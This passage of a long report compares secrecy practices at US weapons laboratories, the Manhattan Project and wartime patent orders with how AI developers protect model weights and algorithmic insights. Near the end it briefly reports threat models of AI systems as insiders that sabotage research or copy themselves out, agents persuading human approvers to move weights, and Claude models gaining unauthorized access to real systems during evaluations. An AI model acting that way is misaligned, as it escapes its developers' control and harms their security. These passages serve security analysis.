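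The laboratory did not mark the classification level of individual documents on the network or keep an inventory of them. GAO concluded that the laboratory therefore did not know whether unauthorized people were opening classified files or whether authorized people were misusing them. A computer also could not easily enforce a rule for Sigma 15 reports if nothing in the files identified them as Sigma 15.

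GAO also checked the training records of 176 users with special privileges on the five systems. All had taken the general annual course, but the laboratory did not require specialized security training for system administrators.

Los Alamos spent about $433 million on the network between 2001 and 2008, in 2009 dollars. Annual spending rose from about $20 million to $80 million, and by the end of that period the network cost roughly $21,000 per user per year. Only $45 million of the total went to the core classified security program, which the laboratory considered underfunded in 2007 and 2008. NNSA responded that it had funded programs according to available resources and risk.

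### Names that stay on the list

An access list becomes less accurate whenever someone changes jobs and nobody updates it. DOE's inspector general measured this in 2008 for sensitive compartmented information, a set of compartments for intelligence. That system is separate from the Sigma categories, but it also relies on authorizing named people and removing them when they no longer need access.

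The inspector general's staff checked 199 of the 969 people on the access list at DOE headquarters. George Lobsenz reported in *Defense Daily* that 17 of them had left DOE or moved to work that did not require access. One had left about six years earlier. If the sample was representative, about 83 of the 969 people on the list should not have been on it.

An outdated entry does not prove that the person read anything. Someone who has left DOE probably also lacks a working badge or computer account. But in a related review of foreign researchers, the inspector general found one who had used a valid badge to enter a laboratory twice in the month after the research assignment ended. Both visits took place after normal hours, and nobody at the site could explain them.

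The DOE inspector general then looked at two field intelligence offices, including the one at Los Alamos. *Internal Controls Over Sensitive Compartmented Information Access for Selected Field Intelligence Elements* (2008) covers database problems, improper access to facilities and the ending of authorizations at Los Alamos. The outdated entries at headquarters are a good argument for the one-year limit that DOE dropped from its Sigma 14 and Sigma 15 rules in 2026.

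### Missing rules and broken rules

| Case | Relevant rule | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons codes moved off a classified system, 1999 | Classified files must stay on classified systems | A scientist broke the rule, and the computers allowed it |
| Two "missing" disks, 2004 | Staff must count the media | Staff falsified the inventory |
| Flash drive, 2006 | Computers must block copying to unclassified devices | The laboratory left ports open, and a worker broke the rules |
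| Headquarters access list, 2008 | People who no longer need access must lose it | Officials did not remove them |
| Unmarked network files, 2009 | No specific policy on marking files in the network's directories | The laboratory had not written the rule |

In most of these cases, a suitable rule already existed but people did not apply it, so a stricter rule would have done little. Locking the ports or setting expiry dates on authorizations would have helped more, because these measures do not depend on someone remembering the rule every day. Somebody still has to put them in place, as the seven years between the 1999 order and the flash drive incident show.

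The network files are different, because even conscientious employees could not follow a marking policy that did not exist.

### Thefts that nobody notices

Incident counts include only the lapses that people report or auditors find. In 2008, GAO cited 57 reported incidents at Los Alamos that had exposed or might have exposed classified information, and it put 37 of them in the most serious group. The true number would be about 63 if the laboratory noticed nine incidents in ten, and 570 if it noticed one in ten. The reports alone are not enough to tell which figure is closer, and deliberate thefts are probably harder to notice than accidents because thieves try to hide them.

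Los Alamos recorded 98 safety, security and environmental incidents in the year before the 2004 stoppage, up from 81 in fiscal year 2002. Senior managers saw this as a worrying trend, but more thorough reporting could also have raised the count.

### Audits from 2025 and 2026

The most recent public audits contain little about need to know at the weapons laboratories. In March 2026, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management Letter* (2026) described security weaknesses found in fiscal year 2025, but only in DOE's unclassified computer systems. A KPMG audit for the DOE Office of Inspector General (2026) found that DOE still lacked a comprehensive inventory of its information systems. The lack of an inventory, like the unmarked files at Los Alamos, makes it harder to know what needs protection. However, the audit covered DOE's general IT management and did not test access to weapons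 data.

In August 2026, the Department of Energy's inspector general reported on badges and site access at Savannah River, a nuclear site in South Carolina. The contractor "generally met" the department's requirements, but there was a gap involving tests for substance abuse, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE watchdog flags security-badge gap at Savannah River Site* (2026).

In a somewhat older case at Los Alamos, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Allegation of Unauthorized Derivative Classifier Reviewing Documents* examined a complaint that an employee had posed as an official who decides whether documents are classified. The inspector general found no unauthorized release of information but recommended four changes to keep unauthorized people from doing such reviews. The case came to light through an anonymous hotline call.

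## What history and statistics show about the cost of secrecy to research

Auditors could estimate what the 2004 stoppage at Los Alamos cost. The harm everyday secrecy does to research is much harder to estimate, because an experiment that nobody thought of leaves no record. Researchers have to measure it by comparing places with different secrecy rules, or inventions that stayed secret for different lengths of time.

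The Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, allows a rough comparison between sites with different secrecy rules. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the Army, kept most sites strictly compartmented, but at Los Alamos the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer let the scientists discuss the whole problem of building a bomb with one another.

### Groves's case for compartments

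Manhattan Project employees could have only the information their jobs required. According to *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a government history from the National Counterintelligence Center, the Army organized employees into small teams where it could and barred each team from discussing the others' work. It split up factory blueprints so that nobody could work out a plant's purpose from one part, and told plant managers to divide their orders for raw materials among several suppliers.

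Groves believed that these limits helped the work as well as security, because they made people "stick to their knitting" instead of indulging their scientific curiosity. That is plausible for someone running a known process in a factory, but much less so in research, where people may not know in advance which facts a job requires.

Laboratories needed formal agreements to exchange information. In June 1943, Groves and Oppenheimer negotiated one with Arthur Compton, who directed the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. The agreement named the people who could exchange data and let them share only data that would benefit work at both laboratories. Taken literally, this barred Chicago from sharing a result that would help only Los Alamos. Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, worried that the rules might be too strict, and within weeks Oppenheimer was troubled by the poor contact with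 other sites.

Compartments can remove most of the possible contact between scientists. If a manager divides 100 scientists into five closed groups of 20, only 950 of the 4,950 possible pairs can still talk, or 19 percent. If a discovery requires combining two facts held by two people chosen at random, there would be an 81 percent chance that those people are in different groups and cannot share them.

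The real loss is smaller if the manager puts people with related work in the same group. A few people who can move between groups also help by carrying facts across. Compton suggested in December 1942 that the project have more of them.

### Szilard's list of delays

Leo Szilard, a physicist at the Chicago laboratory, was a fierce critic of compartments. After the war, he told a congressional committee that compartments had kept scientists from realizing that the project could produce enough uranium-235, the rare form of uranium used in bombs. "We did not put two and two together," he said, and he estimated the delay at eighteen months.

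Szilard had given a more detailed account during the war. Szilard (1944), in *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, prepared notes for a talk with Vannevar Bush, the head of the government's wartime research office. He listed delays that he said he knew about personally:

| What compartments blocked | What Szilard said it cost |
|---|---|
| Talks between two uranium groups at Columbia University | The United States did not realize that a small bomb was possible until Britain pointed it out in mid-1941 |
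| News that one of those groups had a useful uranium compound | A better way of making uranium metal started in mid-1942 instead of 1941, and the project built plants it did not need |
| Talks between Szilard and the physicist Edward Teller | Six months' delay in realizing how important it was to purify plutonium |
| Information for Teller about setting off a bomb | A late start on the theory |
| Talks between Westinghouse's centrifuge team and key colleagues in the company | Slower work on centrifuges for separating uranium |

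The most informative case is from Columbia, where Szilard and Enrico Fermi were studying how uranium atoms split and Harold Urey was studying how to separate uranium-235 from ordinary uranium. From the fall of 1940, Szilard and Fermi could no longer exchange views freely with Urey. Szilard's group had already made the nuclear measurements needed to see that a small bomb was possible, but did not do the simple calculation that would have shown it. A few British physicists, who were free to discuss both subjects with one another, realized that such a bomb was possible.

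This is close to a natural experiment, although the two groups of physicists may have differed in other ways. Less than a year passed between the fall of 1940 and the British warning, so the delay the ban could have directly caused in this case cannot alone account for eighteen months.

Adding up the other delays would not show how long secrecy postponed the bomb either. Some of them overlapped, and a delay held up the bomb only if other essential work was waiting for it. If chemists had learned six months earlier that plutonium had to be very pure, they would still have needed reactors to make it.

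Many of Szilard's other complaints had little to do with compartments. He blamed the government for inadequate funding until the end of 1941, for losing four months with an unsuitable engineering contractor, and for losing another five by moving an experimental reactor from Chicago to Tennessee. However, he argued that scientists from different projects could have warned officials more effectively if they had been free to discuss such decisions together.

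He was also too pessimistic about the compartmented factories. In early 1944, he gave the large plutonium reactors and one of the uranium plants little more than an even chance of working. Both worked, and the reactors supplied the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb.

The project also lost some people because of secrecy. Edward Condon, a physicist from Westinghouse, left Los Alamos after about a month and gave the security policy as a reason. He compared working under it to doing a very hard job "with three hands tied behind your back". Szilard wrote that in Chicago one could graph morale by counting the office lights on after dinner, and that the lights were now out. James Franck, a Chicago chemist and physicist, conceded after the war that the secrecy had been necessary, but still considered the wasted talent and time a "stiff price".

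These accounts cover delay, wasted construction and lost recruits, but they are the recollections and estimates of people who disliked the rules. They are most relevant to an organization that separates its research groups. A small team whose members share the same files would avoid most of the problems on Szilard's list, as long as it included the right people. At Columbia, officials separated two groups before anyone had seen how closely their work was connected.

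### The uranium at Oak Ridge

In at least one case, compartments created a physical danger. In 1944, Oppenheimer sent the physicist Richard Feynman to the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. According to *Searching for a response* (2019), a history of some of Feynman's wartime research, Feynman's task was to keep inexpert technicians from gathering enough uranium in one place to start a chain reaction. Explore Oak Ridge's *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge from Nuclear Disaster* adds that officials there did not have the latest information on how to prevent such an accident.

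Water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily than fast ones. A tank of enriched uranium dissolved in water can therefore start a chain reaction with far less uranium than a bomb needs. A manager who knew only how much uranium a bomb needs could store a dangerous quantity of solution and think it was safe.

In *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman recalls that a colonel wanted him to give a plant's staff safety instructions without explaining how neutrons work. Feynman replied that it was "impossible for them to obey a bunch of rules unless they understand" the reasons, and that Los Alamos could not otherwise accept responsibility for the plant's safety. The officials gave way. *Process Wednesday* (Chemjobber, 2013) reproduces the exchange.

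Feynman believed that the plant would have blown up if nobody had acted. A burst of radiation that killed the people nearby was more likely than a bomb-like explosion, though nobody can say how likely either was. Feynman was also telling a story in which he was the hero. His account is still strong evidence that a need-to-know rule can withhold information from the people who need it most, because the officials who apply the rule may not understand the hazard.

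Feynman solved the problem by explaining neutrons to the plant's staff, who did not need the design of the bomb or access to the rest of the project. An organization can keep most of its compartments if someone who understands the whole system regularly checks what each group needs to know to work safely.

### Open discussion inside the fence

Oppenheimer set out his rules for Los Alamos in June 1943. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* explains that they let people see written material if it would help them work more effectively or maintain security more easily. This was a much looser test than Groves's, since information can help with a job without being necessary for it. Group leaders could approve access to particular items, division leaders could recommend general access for anyone with a clearance, and the library kept a list of who could see secret documents.

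The laboratory also held a weekly technical colloquium. Groves complained that it covered too much of the overall project, while Oppenheimer argued that it raised morale. They agreed to admit the scientific staff but not technicians or other employees. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at Chicago and Oak Ridge, even though Los Alamos badly needed that information. In *Documents from Restricted Data*, Wellerstein describes Oppenheimer's policy as an attempt at a middle ground between Groves's compartments and the complete exchange that most scientists wanted.

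In return, the scientists accepted tight restrictions on their contact with everyone else. They lived on a fenced Army post, and from December 1943 the Army censored their personal mail. At first they could leave the area only in emergencies, and they needed permission from both Oppenheimer and the security office to visit another laboratory. *The Los Alamos Primer* (Serber, 1992) presents the barbed wire and travel limits as conditions the scientists accepted so that they could speak freely inside.

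Night patrols confiscated about 30 documents a week, often because scientists had forgotten to lock them up. Oppenheimer worried that such lapses would give the Army a reason to take over the laboratory's security.

The colloquium may not explain how Los Alamos built two kinds of bomb in little more than two years, because Oppenheimer had also recruited an extraordinary group of physicists and had a very large budget. The compartmented factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford succeeded too, but they mainly had to build and run processes that other people had designed. Their success shows that compartments can suit production, but it doesn't show that they suit research.

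Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, chose a similar arrangement after the war. According to siginthistorian (2022), a blog on the agency's history, GCHQ relied on vetting and had far fewer internal compartments than its wartime predecessor at Bletchley Park. Staff still could not see everything, and access to the agency's reports could be tightly restricted elsewhere in government. This arrangement did not keep out spies. Geoffrey Prime, who worked at GCHQ as a linguist, sold secrets to the Soviet Union for years before his arrest in 1982.

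### The spies at Los Alamos

At least three people spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos during the war. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came with the British mission, passed on detailed information about bomb design. Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist there, supplied data on implosion, which sets off a plutonium bomb by squeezing the plutonium with explosives. Neither knew about the other, and Hall's material helped the Soviets confirm what Fuchs had told them. David Greenglass, an Army sergeant, also stole information.

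Compartmented sites also had spies. Soviet agents obtained information from Berkeley and the Chicago laboratory, and investigators discovered those leaks during the war. They did not learn about the spying at Los Alamos until the late summer of 1945, after the war had ended. The National Counterintelligence Center judges that the Los Alamos material was the most useful to the Soviets. This is partly because the bomb was designed there, so comparing the sites does not isolate the effect of openness.

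Stricter compartments at Los Alamos would probably have reduced the damage from espionage without preventing it. Fuchs worked on the theory of implosion, and his job would have required much of the information he gave away. Greenglass, a machinist, spied despite the rule that kept technicians out of the colloquium.

Suppose that three of the 100 scientists in the earlier example are spies. If everyone shares everything, the spies can take every secret. If the scientists work in five closed groups of 20 and the spies are placed at random, the spies can reach about half of the groups' secrets on average. In this example, closing the groups protects about half of the laboratory's secrets but prevents four-fifths of the possible conversations.

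Szilard had badly underestimated this danger. He wrote in February 1944 that no scientist had ever betrayed a government's trust in wartime, around the time a Soviet agent was cultivating employees of his own laboratory. Groves suspected the wrong man. He kept Szilard under surveillance "despite the barrenness of the results", according to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, while Fuchs and Hall escaped notice.

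On the Manhattan Project, carelessness was far more common than spying. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) cites the project's official history, which records more than 1,500 leak investigations. Investigators found about a hundred instances of espionage.

### Patents that the government kept secret

Patent records provide much better data than the Manhattan Project. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies secrecy orders that the US patent office issued during the Second World War. An inventor who received one could not get a patent or disclose the invention, had no right of appeal, and could go to prison for disobeying. The office issued about 11,200 orders, on subjects from radar to synthetic rubber, and on 30 November 1945 it lifted nearly all those still in force.

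Gross, an economist at Duke University, identified 8,475 of the secret applications in government archives. Of these, 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents because most of them stayed secret after 1945.

Gross measured follow-on work by counting how often later patents cited the secret ones. He relied on differences in how long inventions stayed secret. The orders ended together, so an invention from 1940 could have been secret for five years, but one from mid-1945 for only a few months. Comparing secret patents with others would have been misleading, because officials chose important inventions to keep secret, and those tend to attract more citations anyway.

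An example with invented numbers shows roughly how his method works. Suppose later patents cite 60 percent of the secret patents filed in 1940 and 65 percent of similar patents that were never secret. For patents filed in 1945, the figures are 80 and 70 percent. The secret patents go from 5 points behind to 10 points ahead, which suggests that the longer secrecy of the 1940 patents lowered their chance of being cited by 15 points.

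Gross compared patents in the same technical field and filing year. He also checked 13,131 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open. These showed no similar change, so the way officials selected patents for review does not seem to explain the result on its own.

Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. The difference was clearest in inventions that followed three or four years later, then faded. The country seems to have lost a generation of follow-on inventions to secrecy, though later inventors returned to the ideas.

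The firms also seem to have changed what they worked on. For every additional 10 percent of its wartime patent applications in a field that were made secret, a firm without a research contract was about 4 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the late 1940s. Some of these firms may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks reduced research is more likely, because the effect was larger for small firms, which generally respond less than large ones to changes in how they can protect an invention.

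Secrecy also hurt sales, at least for a time. Gross searched the product catalogs of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a typical catalog, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

### Who still had access

Two of Gross's results matter especially for a team that shares information inside a closed perimeter. Secrecy reduced citations by other companies. It had no visible effect on how often a company cited its own secret patents, so the people who had made an invention could still build on it.

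Inventions by firms with government research contracts also had no detectable loss of follow-on work. These firms could ask permission to share a secret invention with trusted partners, especially military suppliers. They also had the government as a customer, so easier sharing may not be the whole explanation.

Both results suggest that secrecy does much less harm when the people likely to use an idea can still see it. This is encouraging for an AI developer that keeps its weights from outsiders but lets one research team work with them freely, and less reassuring for one that divides its researchers into many small groups, because each group would be cut off from the others' work much as an outside company is.

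The firms' retreat from affected fields is a weaker guide to how restricting model weights would affect AI research. A secrecy order took away a firm's patent and often its sales, which would discourage research even if every scientist in the country could read about the invention. An AI company can restrict access to a model file and still make money from the model.

Gross also tested whether the orders kept inventions out of public view. He took 1,143 new terms from the titles of wartime patents, nearly 100 of them from secret patents, and tracked their use in other patents and in books scanned by Google. Use of the secret terms jumped in 1945, when the orders were ending, which suggests that the inventions had mostly stayed unpublished until then. But the test would not have detected theft by someone like Fuchs working at a firm, because spies do not publish stolen secrets in books.

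The total harm to the country is unknown. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, so the harm may have been limited. Gross warns that he had no good comparison group to test this.

### Losing access to other people's research

The First World War cut many scientists off from research in enemy countries, and a boycott prolonged the separation after the fighting ended. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger, 2018) compared scientists who had relied on the best recent work from abroad with those who had relied on research from their own countries. After the separation began, those who had relied on foreign work published fewer papers in leading journals and produced less work that led to Nobel Prize nominations.

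This is good evidence that scientists become less productive when they lose access to the newest results. But it concerns losing access to an entire foreign literature, and the war disrupted much else. A researcher who can read colleagues' findings but has to ask before copying a file loses far less.

Studies of patents suggest the same. Gross cites research that found benefits for local patenting, citations and licensing when the public got easier or earlier access to patent documents. Some legal scholars doubt that inventors learn much from patents, because lawyers draft them to reveal as little as possible and inventors can often find the same information elsewhere. If these scholars are right, we can probably learn little from these studies about the value of richer material such as working code, unpublished results or conversations with colleagues.

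### What laboratory scientists told reviewers

After the spy scandal of 1999, DOE tightened security at its laboratories, and many scientists complained that it had gone too far. DOE set up the Commission on Science and Security to examine the problem. John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defense, chaired the commission, which had 19 members from science, defense, intelligence, law enforcement and universities. According to the American Physical Society, it covered all of DOE's laboratories because many of the new measures affected unclassified research.

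The commission reported in 2002 that an emphasis on security over science was endangering scientific creativity, according to UPI (2002). It also found that scientists and security officials disagreed deeply about what needed protection, how much it needed and how to provide it. Government Executive's *Dysfunctional management at Energy undermines missions, says report* (2002) adds that the department's complicated management structure made it hard to develop a clear security policy.

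These were the judgments of experienced people, not measurements of lost time or staff. Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham had also asked the commission in advance to reject the idea that more security necessarily means worse science, so Hamre's statement that scientific excellence and sound security "are not mutually exclusive objectives" was as much a starting assumption as a finding.

The complaints may still have been justified. Four years after the report, a worker was able to carry classified files out of Los Alamos on a flash drive because the laboratory had left computer ports open. Security can heavily burden scientists who do unclassified work while leaving an obvious gap in a classified vault, so the total amount of security is a poor guide to how much it hinders research or protects secrets.

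The commission wanted DOE to manage science and security together. DOE said it had begun to carry out 39 of the 45 recommendations, according to the American Institute of Physics, but starting on them does not show that scientists got any time back.

A later National Academy of Sciences review found that laboratory staff and managers still felt micromanaged by NNSA. Lab Manager's *Strained Relations Between NNSA and National Security Laboratories Threatens Quality of Science* reports that the reviewers considered safety and security systems strong enough to need no special attention, and recommended less reporting. They cited a case in which headquarters had tried to overrule a laboratory's scientific judgment on how to do a task. Such interference harms research, but it comes from management, so removing compartments would not fix it.

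The August 2026 orders may enter the contracts of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia at different times, which would give DOE a chance to collect better evidence. If all three laboratories recorded how long staff wait for access to weapon data, researchers could compare the change in waiting times at the first laboratory to adopt the new rules with the trend at the other two. The records would have to begin before the first contract is amended.

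## What security studies advise and what AI developers report doing

AI developers have much less experience guarding secrets than the weapons laboratories do. No inspector general publishes reports on them, so outsiders have to rely on security studies, the companies' own statements and press accounts. A plan to require two approvals gives no protection until the company implements it, and even a control in daily use may fail against a determined thief.

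### RAND's five security levels

The usual starting point is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the research institute RAND. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues began with the attackers. They identified 38 distinct ways of trying to obtain weights and estimated how feasible each would be for different kinds of attacker. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a co-author's security company, these range from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. The report then defines five security levels by the attackers each level should stop:

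| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state cyber agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

SL3 is the lowest security level meant to stop insiders, such as an engineer who copies a file to impress a future employer. If a foreign intelligence service recruits the same engineer and supplies equipment and advice, stopping the theft probably takes SL4 or SL5.

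The estimates are expert judgments because there were almost no publicly known thefts of valuable weights. They are useful for deciding which gap to close first, but meeting the SL3 benchmarks does not show that a company would catch an insider.

Much of RAND's advice resembles practices at Los Alamos. In a newsletter, RAND told AI companies that they could immediately reduce the number of people authorized to access weights, set up insider threat programs and hire outsiders to simulate attacks. The report also advises keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. Los Alamos similarly moved its disks into central libraries and destroyed most of the disks.

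Reducing the number of copies makes two-party approval much more useful. If a company requires two approvals to open the main copy but a researcher has another on a laptop, a thief can steal the laptop copy without either approval. In *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker said some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected companies to confine them increasingly to data centers.

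For SL5, the highest security level, RAND recommends completely isolating the networks used for work on the weights and physically limiting how much data can leave. In 2024, it considered SL5 out of reach and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to achieve it.

AI companies do not publish a verified security level. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. If this outside estimate is right, their security should stop criminals and many insiders, but not a state that makes stealing the weights a priority.

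### Protecting ideas as well as files

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026), RAND extended its framework to algorithmic secrets, which it calls algorithmic insights. The paper identifies 44 ways an attacker could obtain them and proposes five cumulative insight security levels (ISLs) for the same five classes of attacker.

The researchers concluded that insights are harder to protect than weights. An insight may be in source code, a chat message, an experiment's results and several people's heads at once, and someone can pick it up from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. RAND still considers the problem manageable and suggests most leading developers may already be taking the measures required at the lower levels.

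Protecting insights is likely to hinder research much more than protecting weights. A company can keep researchers from copying a file while letting them talk about every experiment they run on it, but it has to limit who hears about the experiment to protect an insight from insiders. Szilard blamed this restriction for delays on the Manhattan Project, and Gross's patent data also suggest that secrecy does the most harm when it cuts off people who would have built on an idea.

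### A draft standard for the highest level

RAND's levels describe what security should achieve, but a company also needs to know what to build. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is an attempt to specify this for the top level. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group, published version 0.1 in March and updated it in June. The standard contains 43 controls in 10 families.

The standard is an "overlay" on SP 800-53, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalog of security controls for US agencies' computer systems. An overlay selects controls from the catalog and adapts them to a particular use. The catalog already includes separation of duties and dual authorization, which requires two people to approve an action, so an AI company does not have to invent either.

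The first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because these take years to prepare. A company can change an approval rule in a week, but it can't quickly add shielding to a finished data center or find hundreds of thoroughly vetted technicians. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

SL5 Task Force (2026) says it aims to let companies activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. This spares researchers the strictest controls until the company thinks it needs them. But AI can change a lot in six months, and a company that waited for clear signs of a state operation against it would probably start too late.

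SL5 Task Force's *Threat Model* also counts AI systems as possible insiders, including models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company. This changes what a second approver has to look for. If an AI agent writes a request to move weights and a tired engineer approves it, only one of the two parties is human, and that person may understand the request less well than the agent does.

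According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the taskforce has worked with over 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, chip suppliers and national security leaders. Their involvement should make the controls more practical, but it also means that companies that will pay for the controls are helping to write the requirements.

The next step is to test the controls, and MATS, a research training program, reports in *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)* that the SL5 team is building prototype data centers in coordination with leading developers. MATS also reports that the team is preparing a new version of the standard and working with NIST and the companies on voluntary industry standards. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national effort to reach Security Level 5 faster.

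Government guidance is less ambitious. In April 2024, the US National Security Agency and several partner agencies advised organizations that run AI models to store the weights in a separate, tightly restricted part of their networks and harden the interfaces used to access the weights. In August 2025, NIST proposed its own overlays for AI systems. Neither document has the legal force of a DOE order written into a laboratory's contract.

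### Anthropic's plans and its exception for insiders

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published more than most AI developers about how it protects weights. It keeps a public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules introduced in 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). An entry from October 2024 describes planned security for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a standard for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain chemical or biological weapons. The company called the plans non-binding but said many of the measures were already in place.

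Under the plan, nobody would have permanent, high-privilege access to weights. An employee who needed access would confirm their identity with a hardware device, give a reason and get another employee's approval. The access would be temporary, with as few permissions as possible. The plan is stricter about duration than DOE's 2026 order on use control data, which puts no end date on an authorization.

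Anthropic also planned research tools that would let people work on a model without direct access to its weights. This could remove much of the conflict between security and research. A tool can show a researcher how a model responds to a thousand prompts without giving them a file to copy. It is less helpful to someone developing a new way to alter the weights, since it may not allow the operation they want to try.

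The company planned compartments based on the type of asset, with several clearance levels and separate permissions for each role. The compartments would cover training techniques and settings as well as files. The company also planned decoys, including fake model weights. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open a decoy, so any attempt is a strong warning sign.

When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it reported using some of the recommended controls. It said it required two-party authorization for access to model weights and limited the rate at which data could leave the systems that held them. The company did not publish tests of how well these controls would stop an employee.

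Earlier that month, Anthropic had narrowed what the standard was supposed to achieve. The previous version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but a revised footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Critics objected that its definition of a sophisticated insider included employees with access to the systems that process weights, who are best placed to steal them.

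Anthropic has some defense against such people despite the exclusion, because two-party approval makes theft harder for an engineer acting alone. But the company did not promise that its ASL-3 security would stop someone like Klaus Fuchs, who had a legitimate job on the Manhattan Project and help from a foreign government.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy, saying it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). The new version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, partly because Anthropic may be unable to meet the highest security requirements alone. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research organization, judged that admitting such limits was better than keeping commitments the company would not follow in practice, but worried that other developers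 would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### Testing what isolation costs

In 2026, Anthropic ran the most relevant experiment on whether tight security would cripple AI research. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of goals and deadlines, Anthropic reports building a prototype of its main workflows and infrastructure under extreme security, "air-gapped" (cut off from outside networks). Staff did real types of work in it to find out how much productivity they would lose.

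Anthropic started the project by April and first planned to finish this phase by 15 May. It then moved the deadline to 30 September so that staff could work on more immediate security improvements. At the time, based on early discussions, the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. In October it reported that it had broadly achieved the phase's goals and planned to run some inference systems in isolated environments soon.

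Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, is a sensible place to start. An inference server needs the weights, some fairly stable software and a narrow channel for requests and replies. A researcher's computer is much harder to isolate because the researcher may want a new software library and a different dataset on the same day.

The roadmap does not give the size of the productivity loss. What Anthropic has published is consistent with a loss of 3 percent or 40 percent, which would have very different implications. The company also prioritized other work over the physical security that a real isolated site would need. Guards, searches and restricted rooms could slow people down further, so the full loss may be larger than the prototype suggests.

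In a second project, Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights, which would help reveal tampering. While developing it, the company added digital signatures to all its internal token traffic, the text fragments going into and out of its models. The signatures caught one very rare, harmless error. This is evidence that the system can detect small irregularities in normal use, but it does not show whether a skilled insider could evade it.

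Anthropic has not yet met its other security goals. By 1 January 2027, it aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI systems to analyze them for suspicious behavior by people or models. By 1 July 2027, it aims to achieve a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements. It reasonably withholds parts of the roadmap to avoid helping attackers, but this will make it hard for outsiders to tell whether it has met the second goal.

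Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the security of model weights among the measures that block harmful actions by the company's own models, along with sandboxes (restricted environments for running software) and reviews of code changes. The same controls can therefore stop both an employee and an AI agent. But an agent can make many more attempts than an employee, and may find a gap that no person would have the patience to look for.

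Several incidents in 2026 involved other parts of Anthropic's security. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during evaluations. An outside evaluator's test environment was supposed to be closed, but a configuration error let the models reach the internet. In April, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a contractor's access reportedly let unauthorized people use Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organizations.

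Neither account describes a theft of weights. People who gain access to a model can send it prompts only until the company cuts them off, whereas someone with the weights can keep using them indefinitely. The incidents do show that a supplier can expose a company even when the company's rule for its own systems is sound.

### OpenAI's project tents

Press accounts from July 2025 describe much stricter compartments at OpenAI. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) attributes the story to the *Financial Times*, which had spoken to several unnamed people close to the company. Many other outlets repeated the same story, so their articles add no independent evidence.

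OpenAI called its policy "information tenting". Each sensitive project had a tent, and only employees admitted to it could know about the work. The best-known example was o1, a model developed in 2024 under the code name Strawberry. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that staff could discuss o1 in shared office space only with colleagues who were also cleared for it. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that the tents separated even senior employees from one another.

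Some staff found these limits almost impossible to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the *Financial Times*. This is a common problem with compartments that follow project boundaries. For example, an engineer who maintains a testing tool used by the Strawberry team might need to see one error message to fix it. If access is all or nothing, the company has to show the engineer the whole project or leave the tool broken.

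DOE's distinction between a general and a specific need to know avoids this in principle, because a person can enter a category and still see only certain reports. OpenAI seems to have moved in the same direction. Maginative reports that OpenAI later refined its approach but kept the compartments.

The staff accounts are good evidence that the early tents frustrated people, but they do not show how much work the company lost. OpenAI released o1 in 2024, so the tent did not stop the project, but outsiders cannot tell whether more open discussion would have produced it a month earlier. People inside a tent may have noticed little difference, since their closest colleagues were in it too.

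The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports that OpenAI also kept internal systems offline unless someone approved an internet connection, to prevent leaks of model weights. Futurism describes this as a "deny-by-default" system. Like a locked computer port, it blocks access even if an employee forgets the rule. The company also introduced biometric access controls, such as fingerprint scanners.

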